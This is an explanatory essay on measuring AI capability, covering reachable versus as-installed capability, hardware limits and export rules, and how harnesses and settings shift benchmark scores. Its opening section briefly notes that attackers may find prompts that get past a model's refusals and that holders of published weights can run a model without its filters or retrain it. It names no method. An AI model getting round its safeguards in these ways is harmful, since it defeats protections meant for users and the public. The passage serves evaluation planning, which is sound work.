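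Testers who look for reachable capability point out that deployed configurations change. A February 2026 test of Claude Code would not have described what users had in April, after Anthropic's changes. Some users also change the setup themselves, and those who intend harm are likely to try harder than the average customer. Testing only ordinary requests would miss a prompt that gets past a model's refusals, but an attacker who finds one can post it online for others to copy.

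The case for this approach is very hard to rebut when a developer publishes a model's weights. The developer cannot recall the file once thousands of people have copied it, so it has to consider before publishing what people may do with the file later. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's filters, write a new harness and train the model further. A test with the original safeguards in place would cover a setup that recipients can discard.

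Both approaches give correct answers to different questions. The choice between them depends mostly on who will have access to the system as a result of the decision. A payroll manager deciding whether clerks may rely on the assistant's totals needs to know how the assistant performs as installed. A developer deciding whether to publish the weights needs to know what strangers could do with them. If the concern is serious harm, it makes sense to test the system with the changes that the least restricted party who will have access could make, within the time and money that party could plausibly spend.

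This rule excludes changes that nobody with access could make or afford. It would still count a smartphone as a reachable autodialer, which accurately describes what the phone's owner could do. But that does not mean the law should treat every smartphone owner as a telemarketer. A finding about capability can inform a law, but lawmakers still have to decide whom the law should cover.

The main weakness of the approach is that testers have to predict who will get access and how much they will spend. Those predictions may be wrong, especially about theft. A company that tests only for what paying customers could do assumes its weights will stay secret.

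### Who can make the change

An ordinary user types requests, attaches files and changes whatever settings the product offers. An API (application programming interface) customer uses their own software to send requests to the model on the vendor's servers. They can write a harness and connect tools without receiving the weights, but the vendor can still refuse requests or close the account.

The developer can change everything, including the training. It can also run the model without safeguards before any customer has access, so a test based only on the planned product would miss what the developer's staff could do. Outsiders who have the weights, whether published or stolen, have nearly as much freedom. They may lack the developer's training data, computers and expertise, but no vendor can cut off their access to the model.

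The table gives the usual position for four changes.

| Change | Ordinary user | API customer | Developer | Outsider with the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden setting | Only if the product accepts it | If the interface accepts it | Yes | Yes, in the software he runs |
| Missing tool | Only if the product can connect to it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New harness | Rarely | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tune | Only if the product offers it | Only if the vendor sells it, and within its limits | Yes | Yes, with enough data and hardware |

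Suppose the payroll assistant has a longer-reasoning setting that the vendor has left out of the menu. Like the locked modules in the Finjan case, everything it needs is already installed. A test for reachable capability should nearly always include such a setting, because it is easy to change, users may discover it, and the vendor could switch it on for everyone in the next update. A report on the assistant as installed should describe how it performs with the setting off.

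A missing spreadsheet is more like JTEK, because someone has to add software that wasn't there. Dyk's distinction is useful for deciding what to credit. If the totals come out right once the administrator has connected the spreadsheet, the credit belongs to the new combination and not to the model alone. But a test of what the office could achieve should still include the tool, because leaving it out would give the manager a misleading answer.

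A new harness can change results a great deal. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored far higher in one harness than in another. For a model sold through an API, testers should assume that some customers will write better harnesses than the vendor's, and they should put at least as much effort into finding a better one as a capable customer would. For a product that accepts only typed questions, a new harness matters much less, unless the vendor plans to replace the current one. Even with such a product, a determined user might copy text back and forth between it and their own program.

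Whether to include fine-tuning depends most on who can retrain the system. It is irrelevant to a clerk who cannot retrain the assistant, but essential if the developer plans to publish the weights. When a vendor sells fine-tuning through its API, testers should try what that service permits, subject to any checks the vendor makes on the training examples.

A claim about fine-tuning should state how many examples and how much computation the tester allowed, because further training has no natural stopping point. A few hundred examples might bring back a skill that the model had stopped showing, while a large enough training run would amount to building a new model. Typhoon's argument fails for a similar reason, since "someone could program it" places no limit on how much work the programmer has to do. A claim about fine-tuning should also say what hardware the other party is likely to have,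 because a copy of the weights is of little use to someone whose machines cannot run the model.

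## Working out what the hardware allows

Three figures on a chip's data sheet provide much of the information needed to tell whether a machine can run a given set of weights. Memory size limits how much of the model the chip can hold. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second the chip can move from its memory to its arithmetic circuits. Peak arithmetic speed is the number of additions and multiplications those circuits can do per second if they never wait for data.

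### The roofline formula

Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, proposed a simple way to combine the two speeds. *RooflineBench* (2026), which applies it to language models on small devices, gives the formula as:

attainable speed = the lesser of (peak arithmetic speed) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

"Operations per byte" is the amount of arithmetic a program does for each byte it fetches from memory. A program that does little arithmetic per byte spends most of its time waiting for memory, so faster arithmetic would hardly help it. Plotted against operations per byte, the attainable speed rises until it reaches the peak arithmetic speed and then stays flat, so the graph looks like a roof.

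Either arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth can limit a language model, depending on whether it is reading a prompt or writing a reply. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a chip reading a prompt handles many tokens together and uses each weight for all of them, so it can come close to its peak arithmetic speed. When the chip writes a reply for one user, it produces one token at a time and has to fetch the weights again for each token, so it does only one or two operations per byte fetched.

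The data sheet for the H100, a widely used AI chip from NVIDIA, lists 80 GB of memory, a memory bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s and a peak of 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The last figure assumes that the chip can skip half the weights because they are zero. For an ordinary model, the peak is half that, about 1,979 trillion.

With 8-bit weights, each weight is one byte and needs one multiplication and one addition per token, or two operations per byte. At 3.35 trillion bytes per second, the attainable speed is 6.7 trillion operations per second, about 0.3% of the peak. The chip would have to do roughly 590 operations per byte before arithmetic became the limit. Companies that serve many users therefore process requests in batches. If a hundred users are waiting for their next token, the chip can fetch each weight once and use it for all of them.

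### A worked example

Suppose the payroll office has one H100 and wants to run a model with 70 billion weights for one clerk at a time. The chip has to fetch every weight once to write a token, so its tokens per second can't exceed its bandwidth divided by the total size of the weights. The table gives this limit for the H100 and for its successor, the H200, which has 141 GB of memory and 4.8 TB/s of bandwidth according to NVIDIA (2023).

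| Bits per weight | Size of the weights | Most tokens per second, H100 | Most tokens per second, H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 140 GB | Does not fit | 34 |
| 8 | 70 GB | 48 | 69 |
| 4 | 35 GB | 96 | 137 |

The H200 and H100 have the same peak arithmetic speed, so the whole difference between them comes from memory. On its web page for the H200, the manufacturer claims that the chip runs the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model 1.9 times as fast as the H100. Bandwidth alone would explain a factor of only 1.4. The H200's larger memory probably accounts for much of the rest, because it leaves room to serve more users in each batch.

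Limits like these can rule out a plan before anyone buys or installs anything. The office allows the assistant two minutes per question, which is enough for about 5,700 tokens on the H100 with 8-bit weights. If the assistant must copy 30 tokens from each of 300 payslips before it adds up the overtime, it needs 9,000 tokens and cannot finish in time. With 4-bit weights, it could finish in just over a minute and a half. But rounding the weights to 4 bits changes the model slightly, so the office would have to test whether it still reads payslips correctly.

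### What the estimate leaves out

A model also stores intermediate results for every token it has read or written so far, in what engineers call the key-value cache, and the chip has to fetch these along with the weights. *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) therefore calculates the least possible time per token as:

(bytes of weights + bytes of cache) ÷ peak bandwidth

The size of the cache in bytes is 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × tokens × 2. The first 2 is for storing both a key and a value, and the last is for the two bytes each number takes up. A typical 70-billion-weight model might have 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and 128 numbers per head, so its cache would take up about 0.33 MB per token. If each of the 300 payslips is 100 tokens long, the cache grows to almost 10 GB. The 8-bit model and its cache would then barely fit on the H100, and the limit would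 fall from 48 tokens per second to 42.

Real systems are slower than the limit. *LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (2026) reports a test of OLMo-2-1B, a model with 1.48 billion weights, on an RTX 3090 graphics card. By the simple estimate, the card could process at most 316 samples per second. The best measured speed was 200 samples per second, 63% of that limit. The paper attributes the shortfall to the cache and to the overhead of starting each small program on the chip. It also reports that increasing the batch size beyond eight samples brought no further gain. This is surprising if fetching the weights was the main limit, so something else may have been limiting the speed.

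The estimate can also be too low, because it assumes that one chip fetches every weight for every token. Some models use only part of their weights for each token. Engineers can also divide a model among several chips that fetch their shares at the same time. In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large one checks them all in one pass, so a single fetch can yield several tokens. The limit of 48 tokens per second therefore applies to one H100 that fetches 70 GB for each token, and other arrangements may exceed it.

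### New software on the same chips

Software can make a system much faster even when the chips and the model stay the same. MLPerf is a set of speed tests run by the industry group MLCommons. In its April 2026 results, NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked chips, produced up to 2.7 times as many tokens per second as it had six months earlier, according to NVIDIA (2026). Both runs used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, and the same power supply. The cloud company Nebius achieved the faster result.

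"Up to" means this was the best case, and the manufacturer chose which comparison to publish. The rack was also new when it was first tested, and software for new hardware often has more room to improve than software for older machines. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* warns against careless comparisons between vendors, who don't all enter the same tests, but that is less of a problem when comparing two results for the same system.

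The speed-up does not contradict the roofline formula, because the first version of the software left much of the rack's capacity unused. But someone who measured the rack in the autumn of 2025 and reported that it could serve at most a thousand users could have been wrong by a factor of almost three by the spring. A measured speed shows what the hardware has done with one version of the software, whereas a calculated limit lasts longer, provided its assumptions still hold.

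The claim "this hardware cannot run it" can go out of date in a similar way. A 70-billion-weight model does not fit on an H100 at 16 bits per weight, but it does once someone publishes an 8-bit version. Even the 16-bit version can run if the software stores the 60 GB of overflow in the server's main memory and copies it across for each token. Over a connection that carries 64 GB per second, this takes nearly a second per token, so a 500-token answer would take about eight minutes. That is too slow for a clerk with a two-minute limit but might be fine for a report that runs overnight. People who say "cannot run it" often mean "cannot run it fast enough", and they should then state the speed required.

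### Disabled circuits and locked functions

A chip may also do less than its circuits allow because the manufacturer has disabled part of it. Manufacturers sometimes permanently disconnect faulty or surplus circuits by burning out tiny fuses. New software cannot restore those circuits, so an assessment can treat them as absent. Other limits exist only in the firmware, the built-in software that controls a device's basic operation, or in the driver, the program through which the operating system uses the device.

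Nvidia used a limit of this second kind in 2021, when cryptocurrency miners were buying up graphics cards meant for gamers. It added a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved its speed, although the circuits could still mine at full speed. Within weeks, Nvidia mistakenly released a test driver that lifted the limit on one of its cards. By 2022, the makers of mining software had also found ways around it.

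At first only Nvidia could make the cards mine at full speed, but later any owner could do so by downloading a program, with no change to the cards themselves.

Some limits are ordinary settings. The H100's data sheet describes its maximum power of up to 700 watts as "configurable", so an owner can slow the chip down to save electricity and speed it up again later. A function disabled by a setting or a firmware lock resembles the locked modules in the Finjan case.

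Such locks also matter to governments. A US rule of December 2024 clarified how export controls apply to software keys, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

### Why export rules set limits on chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China and some other countries, partly to prevent their use in weapons design and military AI. The rules set thresholds based on how fast a chip could calculate, regardless of what software the buyer plans to install. Their main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works on. For the H100, this is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800.

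Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023) gives the main threshold set in October 2023 as a TPP of 4,800. A threshold of 1,600 applied to chips with high performance for their area. Without it, a buyer could have combined many small chips to match one restricted chip.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes these rules, explained some of its reasoning in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). China deliberately develops civilian and military technology together, which the bureau said had made it much harder to identify goods that would have only civilian uses. Installed software would be a poor guide to how a buyer will use a chip, because the buyer can replace it within minutes of delivery. A laboratory can measure a chip before export, but no inspection then can show what programs the buyer will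 run on it a year later.

One commenter objected that programmable chips have no inherent ability to calculate anything. The Typhoon court took a similar view, but it was deciding whether existing products infringed a patent. An export agency has to decide before the buyer has done anything, so it makes sense for the agency to count programs the buyer could add later.

However, arithmetic speed is an incomplete measure. The H100 and the H200 have the same TPP, but the H200 can generate about 43% more tokens per second for a single user. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, therefore used bandwidth as well. It allowed case-by-case review of exports to China, instead of a presumption of denial, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 meets both conditions,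 with a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. Exporters cannot rely on their data sheets alone, because an independent laboratory in the United States must also test a sample from each shipment.

Someone in China can use a chip without owning it by renting time on one in another country. A newer rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), therefore restricts exports to data centers that provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. It has been in force since November 19, 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP in total, counting linked data centers together. That is the peak capacity of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to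 US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

This rule does take some account of software, exempting computing power that customers use only for commercial recommender systems, such as programs that suggest products in an online shop. Two data centers with identical chips and the same Chinese customer could therefore need different permissions. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that chips already installed in a data center can come under the license requirement if their use changes. Regulators still use hardware to decide which chips to look at, but they now also have to find out what people do with them.

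Under the November rule, factories that make chips for other companies also can no longer take a customer's word for how fast a design will be, according to Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*. The reported pause by TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, shows how much trouble it can cause when a factory has to establish a chip's performance itself.

A threshold based on peak performance is stable because new software does not change a chip's total processing performance (TPP). For the same reason, it misses important gains from software. A chip just below the threshold stays there even if better software doubles its useful output.

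### Tesla's promise of self-driving hardware

An export agency only needs to know what a chip might make possible, but a carmaker that sells self-driving as a future feature needs to know that its hardware will be sufficient. etn.se's *Halva Teslas flotta klarar inte självkörning* recounts that Tesla has said since October 2016 that its cars need only a software update to drive themselves. The company later replaced its Hardware 2 and 2.5 computers with a more powerful one, Hardware 3.

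In April 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, conceded that Hardware 3 was not enough either. Teslarati's *Tesla plans to resolve its angriest bunch of owners* quotes him as saying that it "simply does not have the capability" for unsupervised driving, although Tesla had once thought it would. He blamed its memory bandwidth, which is one-eighth that of the next computer, Hardware 4. He offered owners who had paid for self-driving a discount on a newer car or a replacement computer, and said the cameras would need replacing too. The Swedish report says four million cars are affected, about half of Tesla's fleet.

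Owners have heard little since about when this will happen. In July, Tesla gave no timetable or firm commitment, according to Haberler's *Tesla HW3 Donanım Yükseltmesi Belirsizliğini Koruyor* (2026), and Musk pointed to computers still in development rather than to Hardware 4. Shareholders voted a question about free upgrades into fifth place for the October earnings call, but Tesla skipped it and answered questions with fewer votes (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*).

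Cars with newer hardware do not yet drive unsupervised for their owners either. Tesla now aims to offer this in the second quarter of 2027, but only in the areas where its robotaxis operate, as Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones*.

Musk's point about bandwidth follows from the roofline formula. If a car has to fetch all of its driving model's weights for every decision, Hardware 3 can run a model at most one-eighth the size of the one Hardware 4 can run at the same rate. This rules out the larger models that Tesla now seems to think it needs. Somebody may still build a smaller model that drives safely on Hardware 3, but that possibility is little help to a buyer who was promised a self-driving car.

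A more basic problem with the original claim was that Tesla had no way to verify it. "This car has the hardware for full self-driving" means that some program could make the car drive itself safely with the computer and cameras it has. A working program would have confirmed this, but in 2016 nobody had one. Nobody knew how large such a program would be or how good its vision would need to be, so nobody could say how much bandwidth or what cameras it would require. Tesla could reasonably have said instead that it expected the hardware to be enough.

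In 2016, Tesla could have ruled out models above a certain size by calculating that they would run too slowly on its computer, but it could not have calculated whether a model small enough to run would drive safely. The payroll office can likewise work out from the H100's data sheet that an 8-bit model with 70 billion weights will fit, and that it can write at most 48 tokens per second if the chip fetches every weight for each token. To find out whether the model gets the overtime total right, somebody has to run it and check.

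## How much the software around a model changes its results

Running the payroll office's model once shows how well it works in one harness with one group of settings. If it gets 30 of 100 overtime totals right, the administrator can still change a lot about the harness and settings without altering the weights. Some of these changes need no extra computation, while others multiply the computation needed for every answer. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) used published experiments to estimate how much computation some of the changes require. The figures of 50, 10 and 80 times in the table come from that paper.

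| Change | What it does | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Changes the text the model continues, for example by adding solved examples | Time to write it; solved examples can make an answer 5 to 50 times as expensive |
| Sampling | Changes how the software picks tokens, or draws several answers and keeps one | Nothing for a new setting; 20 times the computation for 20 answers |
| Reasoning effort | Lets the model write more intermediate steps before it answers | Up to 10 times the computation in early tests, and a longer wait |
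| Memory handling | Determines which earlier text the model sees at its next step | Usually little; it can save money by shortening prompts |
| Tools | Carry out a search or calculation and add the result to the prompt | Time to connect them; room in the prompt for their descriptions |
| Harness | Changes the loop that calls the model, such as when to check, retry or stop | Days or more of programming; about 80 times the computation for one that explored many possible next steps |
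| Several agents | Divides a task among copies of the model, or has the copies check one another | Roughly in proportion to the number of copies |

Reasoning effort helps because a model does a roughly fixed amount of arithmetic for each token, so it can't work out much if it has to give the overtime total straight away. Writing down a running total after each payslip lets it read that number back when it gets to the next one. Drawing many answers and submitting the most common one helps because correct totals agree with each other, while wrong ones tend to vary.

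Giving an agent more tools does not always improve its results. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites the software company Vercel, which cut an agent's tools from 15 to 2 and reported that the agent's success rate rose from 80% to 100%. Vercel was describing its own product, but the result is plausible because every extra tool lengthens the prompt and gives the model another way to go wrong.

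### Two harnesses for the same games

Memory handling made a very large difference to results on ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that designs tests of general intelligence, built this test from small turn-based games that come without instructions. At each turn the model receives the state of the game as text and picks an action. It has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people can solve all of the games, whereas the best AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

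The score depends on how few actions the model needs compared with human players, so a score of 60% does not mean it solved 60% of the games. OpenAI estimates from the gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

In July 2026, OpenAI investigated why its model GPT-5.6 Sol was performing so badly on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the problem to how the official harness handled memory. OpenAI's models write private reasoning before they act, and they are trained with that reasoning still in the conversation afterwards. The official harness discarded it after every action. Sol still had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not to the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh at each turn. Retained reasoning means leaving this text in the history.

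The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so in a long game Sol lost its record of the early moves. Compaction avoids this by summarizing the conversation when it gets too long and letting the model continue from the summary.

With both settings on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI ran these tests itself. The combined result doesn't show how much each setting contributed.

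In September, ARC Prize tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, on its semi-private games, which it shows to model providers only if they agree not to keep the data. The tests used two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward any notes it saves. The Provider Adapter uses memory features designed by the model's developer, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for six levels of reasoning effort.

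| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

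The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. At maximum effort in both harnesses, the adapter raised the score from 62.7% to 98.6%. The adapter affected the score far more than the effort setting. With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness. The adapter cost less at every effort level, and ARC Prize reports that runs with it took less than a third of the time.

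The score without reasoning rose from 35.2% to 96.7%, even though a model that writes no private reasoning has none to retain. The rise presumably came from compaction or from some other difference in how the adapter keeps the history. In the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with low effort. Perhaps it put more of its thinking into its visible notes, which that harness preserves. The difference could also be chance, because ARC Prize runs each test only once. For the same reason, the small differences among the adapter's scores mean very little.

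ARC Prize's testing policy limits each run to $10,000, and every cost in the table exceeds that. A tester who enforced the limit would have had to stop early and would probably have reported lower scores for the same weights in the same harnesses.

### Which scores can be compared

Testers measuring the effect of a harness have to keep the model, the games and the effort the same, while those comparing two models have to keep the harness and the games the same. Several widely reported comparisons do not meet these conditions.

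| Scores | What differs | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| Sol 13.3%, Sol 38.3% | Harness | What the two memory settings did for Sol |
| Astra 62.7%, Astra 98.6% | Harness | What the adapter did for Astra at maximum effort |
| Sol 7.8%, Astra 62.7% | Model | How much better Astra is in the official harness |
| Sol 7.8%, Sol 38.3% | Harness and games | Nothing definite |
| Sol 7.8%, Astra 99.9% | Model and harness | Nothing definite about either |
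| Claude Opus 5 30.2%, Sol 38.3% | Model, harness and games | Nothing definite |

The 7.8% is Sol's official score. OpenAI's post doesn't say which games it comes from, but ARC Prize uses the semi-private set for its verified scores. The 38.3% comes from the public set, and the two scores can't easily be converted into each other. ARC Prize describes the public games as harder, yet Sol scored higher on them in the official harness. Comparing Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 62.7% also assumes that the official harness in July was the same as the Standard harness in September.

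TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW was one of the outlets that compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. By those figures, Astra scored almost 13 times as high as Sol. When both models used the same harness, Astra scored eight times as high, which is still a very large improvement for a new model.

The comparison with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 overstates Sol's advantage. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* notes that Opus 5 scored its 30.2% in the official harness and would probably do better in Anthropic's own software. TNW reports that Nvidia later built a harness in which Opus 5 cleared every level.

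### A common harness or the developer's own

ARC Prize deliberately chose a plain harness. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* summarizes its reasoning at the launch: the test should measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who built software for the task. ARC Prize also had evidence that such software can make results misleading. In a hand-crafted harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness was made for and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

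That is a good argument against harnesses that contain strategies for particular games. It is much weaker against retained reasoning and compaction, which contain nothing about any game and work the same way on other tasks, such as payroll. Both are very different from a harness that answers nearly all the questions in code, as one did in the experiment by Qian and colleagues.

A better reason for ARC Prize to keep the Standard harness is that it gives every model the same interface. If each developer supplies its own memory software, a difference between two scores may come from the software. ARC Prize also believes a truly general AI should be able to solve the games while deciding for itself what to write down.

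OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings people use in practice. It trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning, and it provides retained reasoning and compaction in its own products, ChatGPT and the programming assistant Codex. A harness that discards every model's earlier reasoning may hurt some models much more than others, depending on how their developers trained them, so using the same interface does not necessarily make the test equal. However, OpenAI recommends its production settings even for comparing models, and such a comparison is between products rather than models.

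The Standard harness is useful for finding out which model copes best when it has to manage its own memory through notes, and the Provider Adapter for finding out how well a customer could get a model to perform with the features its developer supplies. According to TNW, any developer can turn on the features the adapter uses for Astra, so an ordinary API customer could get the higher score. ARC Prize now publishes both results, with labels.

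ARC Prize also tried Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For one maze game, Astra wrote a navigation program, then added programs for combat and for predicting patrol movements. ARC Prize treats the results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, partly because the human players had no such tools.

### Prompts, harnesses and API providers

ARC-AGI-3 could be an unusual case, because forgetting is so damaging in its games. *Why benchmarking is hard* looks at more ordinary tests. The essay is from Epoch AI, a research organization that runs many of these tests itself, but it gives only its authors' views.

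On simple question-and-answer tests, small differences in setup seem to matter little. Epoch's researchers tried several prompts and sampling temperatures with gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI has published, on a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions. A higher temperature makes the software pick less likely tokens more often. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the set is small, and repeated runs with identical settings varied by about as much.

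Harnesses mattered more on longer tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems based on real software bugs, changing the harness shifted scores by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Epoch AI considers the harness the most important choice in setting up such a test, especially for weaker models.

The company that runs the model can affect its results even more. When a developer publishes a model's weights, many companies can sell access to it through their own APIs. Epoch's researchers sent the 198 questions to one such model, GLM-4.6, through different providers. According to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, Epoch's chart shows scores of about 80% with some providers and below 40% with others.

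Much of this gap came from provider errors rather than the quality of the model's answers. Some providers refused requests that came too quickly, while others returned empty replies or cut replies off before the advertised limit. Epoch counted errors that persisted after three retries as wrong answers, which it doesn't normally do, so the figures exaggerate how much worse the model's actual answers were. With gpt-oss, one provider did not receive the requested reasoning-effort setting, and the model performed the same at all three levels. A tester who looked only at the scores could easily have concluded that extra reasoning didn't help.

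Even the choice between two interfaces from the same company can affect a score. The developer MiniMax reports that scores on a customer-service test differed by 23 percentage points between its own interface and the standard one, Chat Completions. OpenAI claims a gain of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from its newer Responses API, which it used for its Sol tests. In May 2026, Epoch AI was still using Chat Completions to test OpenAI's models. Using the standard interface makes it easier to run many models in the same way, but the scores may be a little lower than a well-prepared customer would get.

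Epoch recommends using a standard harness to compare models, and a leading product, such as Claude Code, to find out what the best systems can do. Tests that use a product are harder to repeat because the vendor can change it at any time.

### Separating the model's effect from the harness's

To find out whether the model or the harness matters more, researchers have to test several models in several harnesses. Suppose the payroll office tries two models on 100 overtime totals. Model A gets 60 right in a plain harness and 70 in an elaborate one, while model B gets 50 and 80. The elaborate harness adds 10 correct totals for model A and 30 for model B, an average of 20. Both models average 65 across the two harnesses, but model A is the better choice in the plain harness and model B in the elaborate one.

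Statisticians call this dependence of one effect on another an interaction. *MedicalHarness* (2026) divides the variation in a set of scores into the effect of the model, the effect of the harness, the interaction between them, and the variation between repeated runs.

Two studies from 2026 appear to disagree about whether the harness or the model affects scores more. Zhang and colleagues tested three models in three harnesses on 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified. Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 percentage points, while changing the model within one harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5. They report that the variance due to the harness was 7.8 times the variance due to the model. Variance is based on squared differences, so in percentage points the harness had roughly three times the effect of the model.

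Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, ran a far larger experiment, with eight models, 54 benchmarks (standard tests) and 6,627 tasks. After adjusting for the difficulty of each benchmark, they found a gap of about 45 points between the best and worst models, but only about 9 between the best and worst harnesses.

Most of the disagreement comes from what each team chose to test. Zhang and colleagues picked three models that were close together on a public ranking, and harnesses that ranged from one with no retries or error recovery to one with repeated checks and the ability to return to an earlier state. Shi and colleagues included small, cheap models such as GPT-5-nano alongside leading ones, and ran each model in only two harnesses, both of them working products. The first study is closer to the situation of someone choosing among the top few models, where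 a better harness may improve results more than a different model would. The second is more relevant to someone considering replacing a leading model with a very cheap one.

Zhang and colleagues limit their conclusion to long tasks and models of similar ability, and they don't claim that 7.8 applies elsewhere. They also report that the order of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons between harnesses. This result is less impressive than it sounds, because each score comes from 200 attempts and three of the six reversals depend on a lead of half a percentage point, or one success.

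Results from public rankings are harder to interpret because many benchmarks have their own harness. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) explains that if a harness appears on only one benchmark, nobody can tell whether it is good in general or merely suits that benchmark. The paper's statistical model relies on a few harnesses that appear on several benchmarks.

### METR's experiment with GPT-4

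In 2024, well before these studies, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, examined how much OpenAI's GPT-4 could improve as an agent with further work. It collected 195 tasks, including repairing servers, writing simple programs and answering research questions, none of which it had used while developing its harnesses.

METR started with the base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. In a simple harness, this model succeeded on about 5% of the tasks. The June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained further, reached 30% in the same harness. This gain came from changing the weights, and METR estimates that it was about as large as the gain from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best harness.

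METR then improved the harness by using OpenAI's chat format and adding tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. In the final version, the model proposed eight actions at each step, and a second model chose among them. METR had fine-tuned this second model on 8,947 human ratings but did not change the weights of the model that proposed the actions. The success rate rose by eight points to 38%, but each rate had a margin of error of six points, and the gain was not statistically significant.

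METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to improve a model dramatically once its developer has trained it well for this kind of work. METR may have overestimated the gain from the developer's training, because it spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model. It may also have underestimated the gain from later improvements, because it left out several obvious techniques and had only limited access for fine-tuning.

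The much larger gains on ARC-AGI-3 don't necessarily contradict METR's conclusion. METR was adding features to a harness that already worked fairly well, whereas OpenAI was restoring something its models had learned to rely on. It may be easier to lose a lot of performance with a poor harness than to gain a lot with a clever one. METR also found that two well-known open-source harnesses did noticeably worse than its own simplest version when running the same model.

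### Compute-equivalent gain

A rise from 30% to 38% on METR's tasks is hard to compare with a rise from 13.3% to 38.3% on a set of games. Davidson and colleagues suggested converting such gains into a common unit, the amount of extra training computation that would have improved the model equally. Suppose that training a model took an amount of computation C, and that a new prompt or tool then raised its score. If a model without that improvement would need an amount C′ to reach the same score, then:

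compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

One estimate of the gain from chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning step by step, used Google's PaLM models. On a set of school math problems, adding the technique to the version with 62 billion weights improved results more than switching to the version with 540 billion. Both versions had trained on the same number of tokens, so their training computation was roughly proportional to their size. The estimate therefore treats the technique as equivalent to about nine times as much training computation (540 ÷ 62). The technique required no extra training, but each answer took up to ten times as much computation to produce.

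Most of the improvements that Davidson and colleagues examined had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. Many involved fine-tuning, which typically used less than 1% of the original training computation. The researchers conclude that many people who could never afford to train a leading model could still make one considerably more capable.

The measure can vary enormously between tasks. Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, had a gain of more than 20-fold on math and factual questions but showed no real improvement in translation, even though it had a translation tool. A single multiple is therefore likely to mislead anyone who reads it as a measure of general ability.

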